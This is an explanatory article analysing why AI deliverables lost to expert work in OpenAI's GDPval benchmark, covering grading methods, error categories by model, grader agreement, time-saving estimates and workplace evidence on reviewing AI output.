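# Why AI deliverables lost to expert work in OpenAI's GDPval study

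## How GDPval compared AI work with expert work

GDPval tests how well AI models do professional work. OpenAI released it in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product (GDP) because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. For each task, an AI model and an experienced professional each produce the same finished item, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Another professional from the same occupation then decides which is better, without knowing who made which. When the AI work lost, graders complained most often that it did not fully follow the instructions, because a file, section or chart was missing or a file was in the wrong format. Broken formatting was the second most common complaint, and factual errors were fairly rare.

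That ranking comes from a detailed table that sorts the graders' written reasons, in the version of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The October 2025 version doesn't quite match it, reporting that GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, lost mainly on formatting. In both versions, the reasons come from people explaining why they preferred one piece of work to another, so their meaning depends on how OpenAI set up the comparison.

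### Which work the test covers

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together these sectors make up about three quarters of GDP. In each one, OpenAI looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, it had GPT-4o label the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or manual. It then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of the weighted total was digital. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

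The 60% threshold includes some jobs that few people would call desk work. Lawyers and software developers score 100% on this measure, but concierges score 71% and recreation workers 62.5%. For these last two jobs, GDPval covers only the paperwork, so it includes the documents a concierge writes but leaves out dealing with guests. OpenAI also left out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people.

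The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI wanted résumés that showed promotions, recognition and management responsibility, and it required a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted about one applicant in ten and paid at least $40 an hour. The models were therefore compared with professionals more accomplished than the average employee.

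Each expert based tasks on work from their own career. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished file or text requested. The full set holds 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. In one of these, a member of the occupation checked that a colleague could complete the task from the material provided. OpenAI then published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, as the "gold subset", and had experts grade models' work on them.

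GDPval has five tasks per occupation, so every occupation counts equally, whatever its size. General and operations managers in the US earn about $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet each occupation makes up one forty-fourth of a model's score.

The tasks are long. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts needed an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) for a gold-subset task. Their table of task statistics lists a higher average, 9.5 hours, and a median of 5 hours.

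Graders rated 89% of the tasks in the gold subset as well specified, and the model got one attempt, with no chance to ask a question or revise a draft. The researchers list this as a limitation because people in real jobs often spend much of their effort working out what to do. Precise requests also affect which faults graders find, because a grader can check the deliverable against the request line by line and easily catch omissions.

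The human experts probably had an advantage in covering everything a task required. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the people who wrote the tasks also produced the human deliverables. Someone who bases a request on work they have already done is unlikely to leave out a section the request requires. Reviewers checked that a colleague could do the task, which limits this advantage but is unlikely to remove it.

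### A concierge's manual, from request to grade

The ICLR poster for *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) shows one of the tasks in full. The worker takes the role of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club has a secondary membership, the "hale club", that lets new or prospective members stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home there. Concierges enter the reservations, and the club wants a standard operating procedure for this, which is a step-by-step manual for staff.

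The request includes two Word documents, one with the written steps for making a reservation and one with screenshots of the software. The worker must combine them into a single PDF that covers every step, tool and system, with the screenshots as a visual guide. The PDF should be easy to follow, professionally branded and usable in print and on screen. The whole concierge team will use it as the official reference, so everyone enters reservations accurately and in the same way.

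The steps and screenshots already exist, so the task isn't intellectually hard. It requires putting them into one document in the right order, with each screenshot beside the step it illustrates, so that the club could hand the document to a new employee.

A grader could still find plenty to fault. The faults that follow are illustrations, not results from the study:

- The model returns a Word file, or a message promising a PDF with nothing attached. Or the PDF arrives, but without the screenshots or with a step missing. These are instruction-following errors.
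- Everything is there, but the screenshots run off the page or cover the text, which is a formatting error.
- The manual tells the concierge to click a button that appears in neither reference file. This is a factual error, and arguably the worst of the lot, because a manual like that could look perfect until somebody tried to use it.
- The manual has no definite mistake in it, but the human expert's version is clearer and looks more like something the club would issue. The grader prefers it, and the model takes a loss all the same.

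Some faults could fit more than one description. For example, if the model shrinks a screenshot until it is unreadable, one grader might call that bad layout and another might call it a missing visual.

### How the graders judged

Graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables by how well they met the request. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, describes a grader comparing two deliverables, one from the model and one from the human expert. The October 2025 version of the GDPval paper gives the number as "two or more", so some graders may have ranked several at once. Either way, each model deliverable received a win, a tie or a loss against the human one.

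Graders read the work much more closely than most AI output is read. On average, a comparison took them over an hour. Their first comparison on a particular task took 109 minutes, more than a quarter of the time the expert had needed to do the work.

Graders also wrote out their reasons, and OpenAI later sorted these to find out why models lost. Graders were justifying a preference, so they may not have listed every error. A grader who rejected a manual because half of it was missing might not mention a wrong phone number on page two, and errors in a winning manual can go unmentioned too. How often graders cited a fault therefore does not reliably show how often it occurred.

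OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and gave each result to three graders. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model over 220 tasks. These are weaker evidence than 1,980 comparisons on separate tasks would be, because all nine comparisons on a task share one request. If that request suits a model badly, the same weakness can show up nine times. Each occupation has 45 comparisons, but they come from only five tasks.

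The models also had different tools. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, partly because those apps handled files better than the programming interfaces. The OpenAI models had web search, a tool for running code and extra software libraries. The graders were therefore comparing the output of a model plus its file-handling software, and some of the missing or unusable files may have been caused as much by the software as by the model.

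### The scores in 2025

The usual summary of the results is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's deliverable as good as the expert's or better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for the later GPT‑5.2, so the 2025 scores are now out of date. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 34.1% for OpenAI's o3 and 12.4% for GPT-4o, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 well above GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from spring 2024 and GPT-5 from summer 2025, so OpenAI's rate roughly tripled in a little over a year.

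TechRadar presents these percentages as how often the AI did better than the expert, but they also include ties. The paper's own cost analysis defines "win rate" as the share of model deliverables that graders rated better than the human one. However, the rates it lists, 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, are almost exactly the win-or-tie rates, so they probably include ties too.

Results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain text, against 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suspects that attractive layout sways graders even when the content is no better, an advantage plain text lacks. That may be right, but these figures can't confirm it because, as Patwardhan and colleagues caution, the plain-text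 tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Separating the two explanations would require showing graders the same content with and without the layout.

### How much weight one verdict can bear

Professionals who graded the same deliverable often disagreed. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

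agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders who both prefer the model's work get an agreement score of 1. If one prefers it and the other calls a tie, they get 0.5, and if they reach opposite verdicts, they get 0. The researchers averaged these scores over every pair of graders who had judged the same deliverable, then over all deliverables, and found 70.8% agreement.

That is weaker agreement than it may sound. At most 71% of grader pairs gave the same verdict, and the share is lower if any pair got half credit. Some of that agreement could also be chance. Leaving ties aside, two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. For a weak model, chance agreement is higher. If two graders each picked the human's work at random 88% of the time, roughly GPT-4o's loss rate, they would agree on 79% of deliverables. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, so it must have been lower for the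 stronger ones, whose losses are more interesting. The researchers attributed the higher agreement to weaker models' work being easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. On the same measure, it agreed with a human grader 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the humans agreed with each other. OpenAI doesn't treat it as a replacement for human graders, and the small gap may reflect disagreement among the experts as well as the quality of the automated grader.

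Much of this disagreement between graders should average out over 1,980 comparisons, which makes the win-or-tie rate more stable than any single verdict. Another grader with the same qualifications might have called a particular loss a tie or a win, and the written reason for that loss is only one grader's explanation of their choice.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have been able to tell which model wrote which deliverable. A grader who spotted the AI version might have marked it down out of distrust or been more lenient because it was better than expected, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Asking graders to guess the author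 after each verdict would be an easy way to measure how often they could tell.

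## What graders said was wrong with the AI work

The graders wrote thousands of critiques to explain their judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues read them and found that most concerned whether the model had followed the instructions, got its facts right or formatted its files properly. They then had an AI model sort every critique into these three categories and into narrower subtypes. They did this for Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 high, which is GPT-5 set to spend more effort on reasoning.

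A model assigned the labels using only the graders' critiques, so each label reflects what a grader complained about, whether or not the complaint was fair. The researchers don't name the model or report how often a person would have picked the same label.

A footnote in the October 2025 version adds that Patwardhan and colleagues allowed at most one label per comparison and left the label blank when the grader's reason was unclear. If a grader complained about both a missing section and an ugly layout, only one complaint counted.

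### The seven subtypes

The Decoder describes a GDPval task in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and delivers a 3D model and a PowerPoint presentation. The paper names its seven subtypes without defining them, but invented examples from this task show roughly what each one means:

- Omits requested deliverables: the presentation arrives, but the 3D model doesn't.
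- Omits required content: the request asked for a parts list, and the slides don't have one.
- Omits required visuals: the slides describe the bench in words, although the request asked for a drawing.
- Delivers wrong format: the presentation arrives as a Word document.
- Provides unusable files: the 3D model arrives, but the file won't open.
- Broken formatting: the slides open, but labels cover the drawing or run off the edge.
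- Produces factual errors: a wrong calculation leads to a motor too weak for the cable.

The ICLR version gives the results for each model as percentages of all its comparisons, including wins and ties. The totals below are sums of the published rows, assuming the one-label rule still applied.

| Fault | GPT-5 high | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits requested deliverables | 1.36% | 1.77% | 6.01% | 7.78% |
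| Omits required content | 5.40% | 3.79% | 8.23% | 8.23% |
| Omits required visuals | 2.47% | 2.42% | 3.43% | 3.23% |
| Delivers wrong format | 0.81% | 0.56% | 4.90% | 4.19% |
| Total, instruction-following errors | 10.04% | 8.54% | 22.57% | 23.43% |
| Provides unusable files | 0.81% | 0.96% | 0.86% | 1.36% |
| Broken formatting | 5.05% | 2.58% | 8.18% | 4.65% |
| Total, formatting errors | 5.86% | 3.54% | 9.04% | 6.01% |
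| Produces factual errors | 2.22% | 2.68% | 3.18% | 3.43% |
| Total, all labelled faults | 18.12% | 14.76% | 34.79% | 32.87% |

Instruction-following errors were the most common category for all four models, ranging from 8.5% of comparisons for Claude to 23.4% for Gemini. Formatting errors ranged from 3.5% to 9.0% and factual errors from 2.2% to 3.4%. Omitted content was the most common subtype for every model, though only slightly more common than broken formatting for GPT-5 and Grok.

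A critique can't show why the content was missing. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, separates two causes by searching the record of what the model did. In some cases, the model never looked into what the user needed. In others, it found the information but left it out of the delivered files or put it where the user was unlikely to notice. A GDPval grader who saw only the finished file would have made the same complaint in both cases, but the first requires more research, while the second might only require the model to check its draft against the request.

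The low figures for factual errors may be undercounts. A missing file is easy to notice, but finding a wrong number may mean redoing the calculation, and graders spent far less time on each comparison than the experts had spent on the work. The one-label rule could also have left a factual error unrecorded when the work had a more obvious fault. *EverydayBench* scores each component of the work separately, and two thirds of the frontier models' research deductions were for values that the cited page didn't support. It tested newer models on different tasks, so this doesn't show that GDPval's graders missed errors, but it does suggest that invented or unsupported figures are easier to find when someone checks each one.

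Formatting faults were also more common than the labelled complaints about them. Describing a separate experiment on prompting, Patwardhan and colleagues report that black squares had affected more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 generated, but broken formatting was the labelled complaint in only 5% of GPT-5's comparisons. Many tasks didn't call for a PDF, but the gap is still large. Graders must often have seen a formatting fault and given another reason for their choice, or preferred the AI work anyway.

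### Was formatting GPT-5's main problem?

In the October 2025 version, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that Claude, Grok and Gemini lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors and had the fewest instruction-following problems. OpenAI's September release contains the same sentence.

The ICLR version leaves that sentence out, and its table contradicts both claims about GPT-5. GPT-5 made 199 instruction-following errors and 116 formatting errors in 1,980 comparisons, when the table's percentages are converted into counts. Claude made 169 instruction-following errors. The October version also said GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, but in the table Claude has fewer than Grok.

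In both versions, the caption to the chart of error types gives failure to follow instructions fully as the most common reason AI work lost across models. That fits the later table. It could also fit the October text, since GPT-5 could be an exception to the overall pattern.

The researchers don't explain the change. Sorting borderline complaints differently could account for much of it. Missing visuals are an obvious candidate, because a report without a requested chart both ignores an instruction and looks unfinished. If missing visuals counted as formatting errors, GPT-5 would have more formatting errors (8.3%) than instruction-following errors (7.6%). The other three models would still have more instruction-following errors, though only barely for Claude (6.1% against 6.0%). That matches the pattern the October version described, but GPT-5 still wouldn't have the fewest instruction-following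 errors, so something else must have changed as well.

On the ICLR poster, Patwardhan and colleagues softened the older claim, describing GPT-5's losses as "more concentrated in formatting issues". They also called instruction-following the dominant failure for all models. Both statements can be true because formatting makes up a larger share of GPT-5's labelled faults (32%) than of Grok's (26%), Claude's (24%) or Gemini's (18%), but it is not GPT-5's largest category.

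The ICLR text still claims that GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions, which is harder to defend. Its examples are producing the requested format and including all requested sections, and Claude has the lower error rate on both. The overall difference between the two models is only 30 comparisons out of 1,980, which could be chance, so it seems fairest to call them about equal and well ahead of Gemini and Grok. OpenAI's account of GPT-5's strengths has also changed. In its announcement, OpenAI praised GPT-5's accuracy and gave finding domain-specific knowledge as the example, while the October paper's examples of accuracy were following instructions and calculating correctly.

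The ICLR table deserves more weight than the October sentence because it is newer and gives numbers for each subtype, but it ranks only labeled faults.

### Most losses have no label

The faults graders named cover at most about 30% of GPT-5's losses and about 28% of Claude's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, or roughly 1,210, but only 359 of its comparisons have a label naming a fault. Claude had roughly 1,040 losses and 292 labels. The real shares could be lower, because some labels may belong to work that won or tied.

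The labels probably explain more of Gemini's and Grok's losses. Both models scored between GPT-4o and Claude, so they lost between 52% and 88% of their comparisons. If all their labels belong to losses, the labels cover 38% to 63% of Gemini's losses and 40% to 66% of Grok's. Weaker models plausibly lose more often for reasons that are easy to name, such as failing to deliver a file.

Some of the blanks presumably come from vague critiques. Others may come from clear critiques that fit none of the three categories, because none covers work that is complete, correct and tidy but not as good as the expert's. A grader who wrote that the human's legal memo showed better judgement gave a clear reason, but it isn't an instruction-following, formatting or factual error. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar", which suggests that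 many losses were of this kind.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on remote freelance work, used a similar method and did find faults of this general kind. It grouped the written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations and found problems ranging from poor general quality to specific defects, such as missing components, shortened videos and inconsistencies between files. Corrupted files affected 17.6% of deliverables. GDPval's much lower rates for unusable files aren't directly comparable, because the projects differ and GDPval counted only faults that fit its own labels. But a category for general quality would probably have filled some of GDPval's blanks.

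The blanks also limit how much the labels can explain about the ranking of models. Claude's win-or-tie rate was 8.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 had only 3.4 points more labelled faults, including 2.3 points from formatting errors. The labels therefore leave more than half of Claude's lead unexplained. OpenAI attributes Claude's results partly to its document formatting and slide layout, and a better-looking slide deck can win even when the other deck has no formatting errors.

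The unlabelled losses could change the order of GPT-5's faults. Its instruction-following errors outnumber its formatting errors by 83, but at least 850 of its losses are unlabelled. If formatting complaints outnumbered instruction complaints by more than 83 among those losses, formatting would come first. Nothing published so far shows that they did, but a second round of labelling, with more categories and room for more than one fault, could settle the question.

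### Were missing files the model's fault?

Gemini and Grok did much worse than Claude and GPT-5 at delivering the right files. Missing deliverables and wrong formats together came to 12.0% of Gemini's comparisons and 10.9% of Grok's, against 2.3% for Claude and 2.2% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files. The apps OpenAI ran them in may be part of the reason, if those apps couldn't produce the required file types.

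The paper's table of file capabilities is weak evidence for this, because it is a poor guide to what each model could deliver with the tools it had. As outputs, it lists plain text and audio for Gemini and only plain text for Grok, while Claude could also make PDFs, images and simple data tables using tools. But it also lists only plain text for GPT-5, which produced PDFs and PowerPoint files in the test and rarely left out a deliverable. Nor does it list PowerPoint or Excel for Claude, which did well on both.

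The apps may also have had trouble reading the reference files, which came with about two thirds of GDPval tasks. The researchers observed that PDFs, Word documents and images worked in Grok, but audio files didn't and zip archives were unreliable. If the app couldn't open a file, a grader might think the model had ignored the reference data, a fault the researchers also reported for both Gemini and Grok.

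If the apps caused every missing file and wrong format, an assumption that is surely too generous to the models, removing these errors would cut the instruction-following gap between Gemini and GPT-5 by about 73%, and the gap between Grok and GPT-5 by about 70%. The order of the categories wouldn't change, because omitted content and visuals alone would still account for 6.2% of comparisons for Claude, 11.5% for Gemini, 7.9% for GPT-5 and 11.7% for Grok, which is more than formatting errors for each model.

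A better test would give all the models the same tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since rerun the 220 published tasks in roughly this way. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the models as working on the tasks as agents and producing files. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, reports that every model gets only a command-line terminal and the web. AI judges then compare the models' work. This compares the models more fairly, but the main result is an overall rating, which doesn't show how many files were missing.

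*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, records a delivery failure when at least one required file is missing or empty. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet worked in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model create and edit files directly, it delivered every required file in all 60 PowerPoint tasks. So a suitable model with proper file access can avoid this fault, at least for slides. The result doesn't show how much Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 would have gained from the same access in 2025.

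### Plain text was the weakest format

Models had their lowest win rates on plain text, which has hardly any layout to break, so broken layouts were probably not the main reason AI work lost. Claude won 14% of the time on plain text and GPT-5 won 22%, compared with 45% and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder reports win rates of 50% for Claude and 49% for GPT-5 in the mixed group of other formats.

This is decent evidence that formatting errors can't explain most losses, although the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations than the others. There were also fairly few of them, since more than 80% of all deliverables were PDFs, Excel files or other formats, and some of the rest were PowerPoint files.

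Comparing two models on the same file format controls for occupation, because both faced the same tasks. GPT-5 beat Claude by eight points on plain text and trailed it by nine on Excel files. This is consistent with presentation hurting GPT-5 more than Claude, and graders gave GPT-5 about twice as many labels for broken formatting. Both models still lost to the experts most of the time on plain text, where content or writing seems a more likely cause than layout. Counting the labels separately for each file type would test this, but the paper gives only the overall figures.

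Plain text is sometimes the easier format for AI. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), AI agents scored lower on the 58 tasks that required them to create or edit a file than on the 422 that required a written message. The drop was 4.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2% for GPT-5.2 and 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. APEX-Agents checks the work against set criteria, whereas GDPval compares it with an expert's. A model could meet every stated criterion and still lose to a professional who writes better, so GDPval's low plain-text scores may partly reflect how good the human writing was.

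## What a failed deliverable costs its user

Work that lost to an expert's may still have been good enough to use. To find out how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues gave a subset of GPT-5's losses to other occupational experts, who sorted them into four groups:

- Catastrophic (about 3%): using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong. Examples include insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.
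- Bad (about 27%): the work is unfit for use but not offensive or dangerous, such as an incoherent or irrelevant answer.
- Acceptable but subpar (about 48%): someone could use the work, but the expert's was stronger, perhaps because it had more helpful detail.
- Model better (about 23%): the new grader disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work.

About seven in ten of these losses were therefore usable. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, and 29% of the regraded losses were bad or catastrophic. Multiplying the two suggests that about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. About 1.6%, or one in sixty, were catastrophic. (Taking 3% of 61% gives 1.8%, but the 3% seems to be rounded up, since the bad and catastrophic groups together make 29% rather than 30%.)

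This estimate assumes that the subset was typical of GPT-5's losses and that every win or tie was fit for use. The second assumption favors GPT-5, because a grader can prefer the better of two poor deliverables. If 5% of the wins and ties were also unfit, the total would be about 20%.

The researchers didn't publish the same ratings for the experts' work, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the 18%. They also didn't break down severity by the types of fault graders had named. Factual errors might explain most of the catastrophic cases, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

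### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, against the experts' average of 404. That makes GPT-5 90 times faster, as long as nobody checks or repairs its work. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a more realistic case, in which a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

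T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs to do the task and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. The researchers used GPT-5's win rate of 39% for w. For R they used the 109 minutes of a grader's first comparison. This gives

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes out of 404, which makes the work 1.12 times faster. The work also becomes 1.18 times cheaper, since an expert's work on a task costs $361 on average and a review costs $86, while GPT-5 costs less than a dollar.

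Trying the model saves time only if T is less than H. That requires M + R to be less than wH, or

w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

GPT-4o, at 12.5%, was far below this threshold, and by OpenAI's figures using it would have made the professional about 15% slower. At 29.1%, o4-mini roughly broke even.

Review time accounts for nearly all of the threshold. A model that answered instantly would still need to succeed 27% of the time, but halving the review time would lower the threshold to about 15%. The 109-minute figure may overstate how long an ordinary user's review takes, because GDPval's graders had to read the expert's deliverable as well as the model's. But some faults are harder to see without an expert version for comparison, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

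The threshold also depends on the length of the task. At the median length of five hours, with the same review time, it rises to 38%, and GPT-5 would save almost nothing. This is a pessimistic case, because shorter tasks presumably take less time to review.

### What if the work needs less repair?

OpenAI's formula treats every loss as useless, although most losses were usable according to the second grading. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, replaces this assumption with a range of speed-ups, from 1.12 times if every failed draft needs a complete redo to 3.56 times if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model couldn't exceed 3.56 times while somebody spent 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable.

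The two middle rows of this table are illustrations, not results from either paper.

| What the expert does after review | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Redoes every loss | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| Repairs every loss in half the time of a redo | 237 minutes | 1.7 times |
| Redoes only bad and catastrophic work | 185 minutes | 2.2 times |
| Needs no time for repairs | 113.5 minutes | 3.56 times |

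The 2.2 figure is probably most realistic for an internal memo, where "acceptable but subpar" work is often good enough. It is less realistic for a client pitch, where a weaker deliverable might lose the business.

A better model also saves time, though less than its score might suggest. OpenAI reported a 70.9% win-or-tie rate for GPT-5.2. At that rate, a user who redid every losing deliverable would get a speed-up of about 1.75 times, if generation and review took as long as they did for GPT-5.

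### Retrying and longer tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the expected time if the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt has a chance w of success, this takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, 1.39 times faster than the expert alone.

The 1.39 figure holds if every task has the same 39% chance of success. If half the tasks instead have a 60% chance and half have 18%, the average chance is still 39%, but the easier tasks take 189 minutes each and the harder ones take 631, because they need between five and six attempts on average, each with a full review. The average time is then 410 minutes, so the speed-up falls to 0.99 and the AI saves no time. A professional who could spot the harder tasks in advance and did those without AI would still get a speed-up of 1.36.

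Patwardhan and colleagues report that win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. This reduces the time saved even with a single attempt, because the tasks most likely to need redoing also take the longest to redo. For example, suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes with a 50% success rate, and half take 708 minutes with a 28% success rate. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up drops from 1.12 times to about 1.03 times.

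The researchers say their formula understates the benefit of using the models in some ways. People improve their prompts after a failed attempt and review faster as they get used to the task. Human work also often needs review and isn't always good enough. If the expert's own work also needed a 109-minute review, the single-attempt speed-up would be about 1.20 times.

GDPval also notes that a catastrophic mistake can cost far more than the time it takes to redo the task, yet the formula counts it the same as any other loss.

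### Missing files and wrong figures

A missing file does the user little harm if they notice at once and ask again. A wrong figure is harder to find. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, explains that someone checking AI work doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take, so it is hard to know when to stop looking. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of checking AI work, people may get worse at catching errors as models make fewer of them.

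Lijo treats checking as a search. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. To illustrate, suppose κ is one minute for a missing file and 60 minutes for a wrong calculation. A five-minute look would catch the missing file 99% of the time and the wrong calculation 8% of the time. Even a 109-minute review would miss about one wrong calculation in six. OpenAI's formula, as Lijo notes, assumes that review catches everything.

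The harm from missed errors can be measured in minutes, like the time saved. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors that get through per task. The result is the longest each error can take to fix before the AI stops saving time overall. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task. If using it let through one extra serious error in every hundred tasks, the saving would disappear once such an error took more than 4,400 minutes, or about 73 hours, to fix. Few mistakes in an internal slide deck would take that long, but a wrong figure in a signed contract easily could.

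Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment with consultants, on a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each, so the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. Because GPT-4 is an old model and the task was deliberately unfavourable, the results are weak evidence about current tools. But they show that people can get faster and less accurate at the same time, which would look like a success in a study that only timed them.

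People also miss many errors when checking is their only task. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which 416 people judged AI answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. They caught 36.7% of the errors when working alone and 20.6% with help from an AI assistant. GDPval's expert graders would probably do better, but it seems optimistic to assume that review catches every error.

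### Evidence from workplaces

The best-known workplace figures are about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the person who receives it. Researchers from Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in August and September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 40% of them had received workslop in the previous month and spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

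The added time is much less than two hours. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Most of the two hours therefore seems to replace time somebody would have spent on the work anyway.

BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to employees who received workslop, 41% of the total according to The Next Web (2026). If it applied to all 10,000 employees, the cost would be $22 million a year.

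Collins's more basic objection, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (2025), is that the survey covered poor work that people believed came from AI, but not good AI work or the time it saved. The survey also can't show what the same colleagues would have sent without AI, and some of them would have sent bad work anyway. It is decent evidence that people spend time repairing AI work, but it can't show whether AI wastes more time than it saves.

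HR Dive reports that a survey of 3,200 leaders and employees for Workday, a business software company, found that rework cancelled out roughly 37% of the time AI saved. Workday's *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026) describes this rework as fixing mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking output. By OpenAI's formula, review and repair would cancel out 89% of the time GPT-5 saves, or about 45% if the expert redid only bad and catastrophic work. Workday's figure is closer to 45%, perhaps because people at work accept subpar deliverables, check them less thoroughly or use AI mainly where it does well.

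Both surveys rely on people's own estimates of their time, which can be badly wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that they took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In Lijo's reanalysis of the data, fixing code after a colleague's review took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

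The most detailed workplace records also come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and so did the number each reviewer had to handle. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review came to cover more changes than human review.

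The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after approval, which suggests that lighter human review didn't let many more serious faults through. The same may not be true of the reports and spreadsheets in GDPval. Software has automated tests and a permanent record of every correction, but a wrong figure in a memo may go unnoticed, or a colleague may fix it without telling anyone.

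## Which failures can be prevented, and which persist in newer models

Many of GPT-5's faults were obvious formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that made the model inspect and correct its files before submitting them. This eliminated one common fault, but most of GPT-5's PowerPoint files still had serious errors.

### The checking prompt, step by step

Part of the prompt lists rules for avoiding known problems. GPT-5 had to make its PDFs with LibreOffice, a free office suite, because other software sometimes left odd marks. It had to use fonts that work on every system and avoid the non-breaking hyphen, which some computers display badly. Everything the user asked for had to be in a file, with at most four sentences of accompanying text. If part of the task was impossible, GPT-5 had to say so in that text.

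The model then had to carry out five checks:

1. Convert every page, slide and spreadsheet into images.
2. Look at each image, zooming in where necessary, for text or graphics that are cut off, overlapping, distorted, blank or hard to read.
3. For highly visual work such as slides and PDFs, write code that looks for blank pages, overlaps and anything running off the page, and check any page limit.
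4. Summarise the instructions for the deliverable and match them to the parts of the work that carry them out.
5. Open the final files to make sure none is corrupted, and confirm that they are exactly the files to submit.

If a check turned up a formatting problem, GPT-5 had to fix it and go through all five again.

For the golf club's reservation manual, looking at the page images should reveal a screenshot that runs off the page, and checking the manual against the task instructions should reveal any missing screenshots. But an instruction for the concierge to click a button that doesn't exist could pass every check, because none of them involves comparing the content with the reference files or redoing a calculation.

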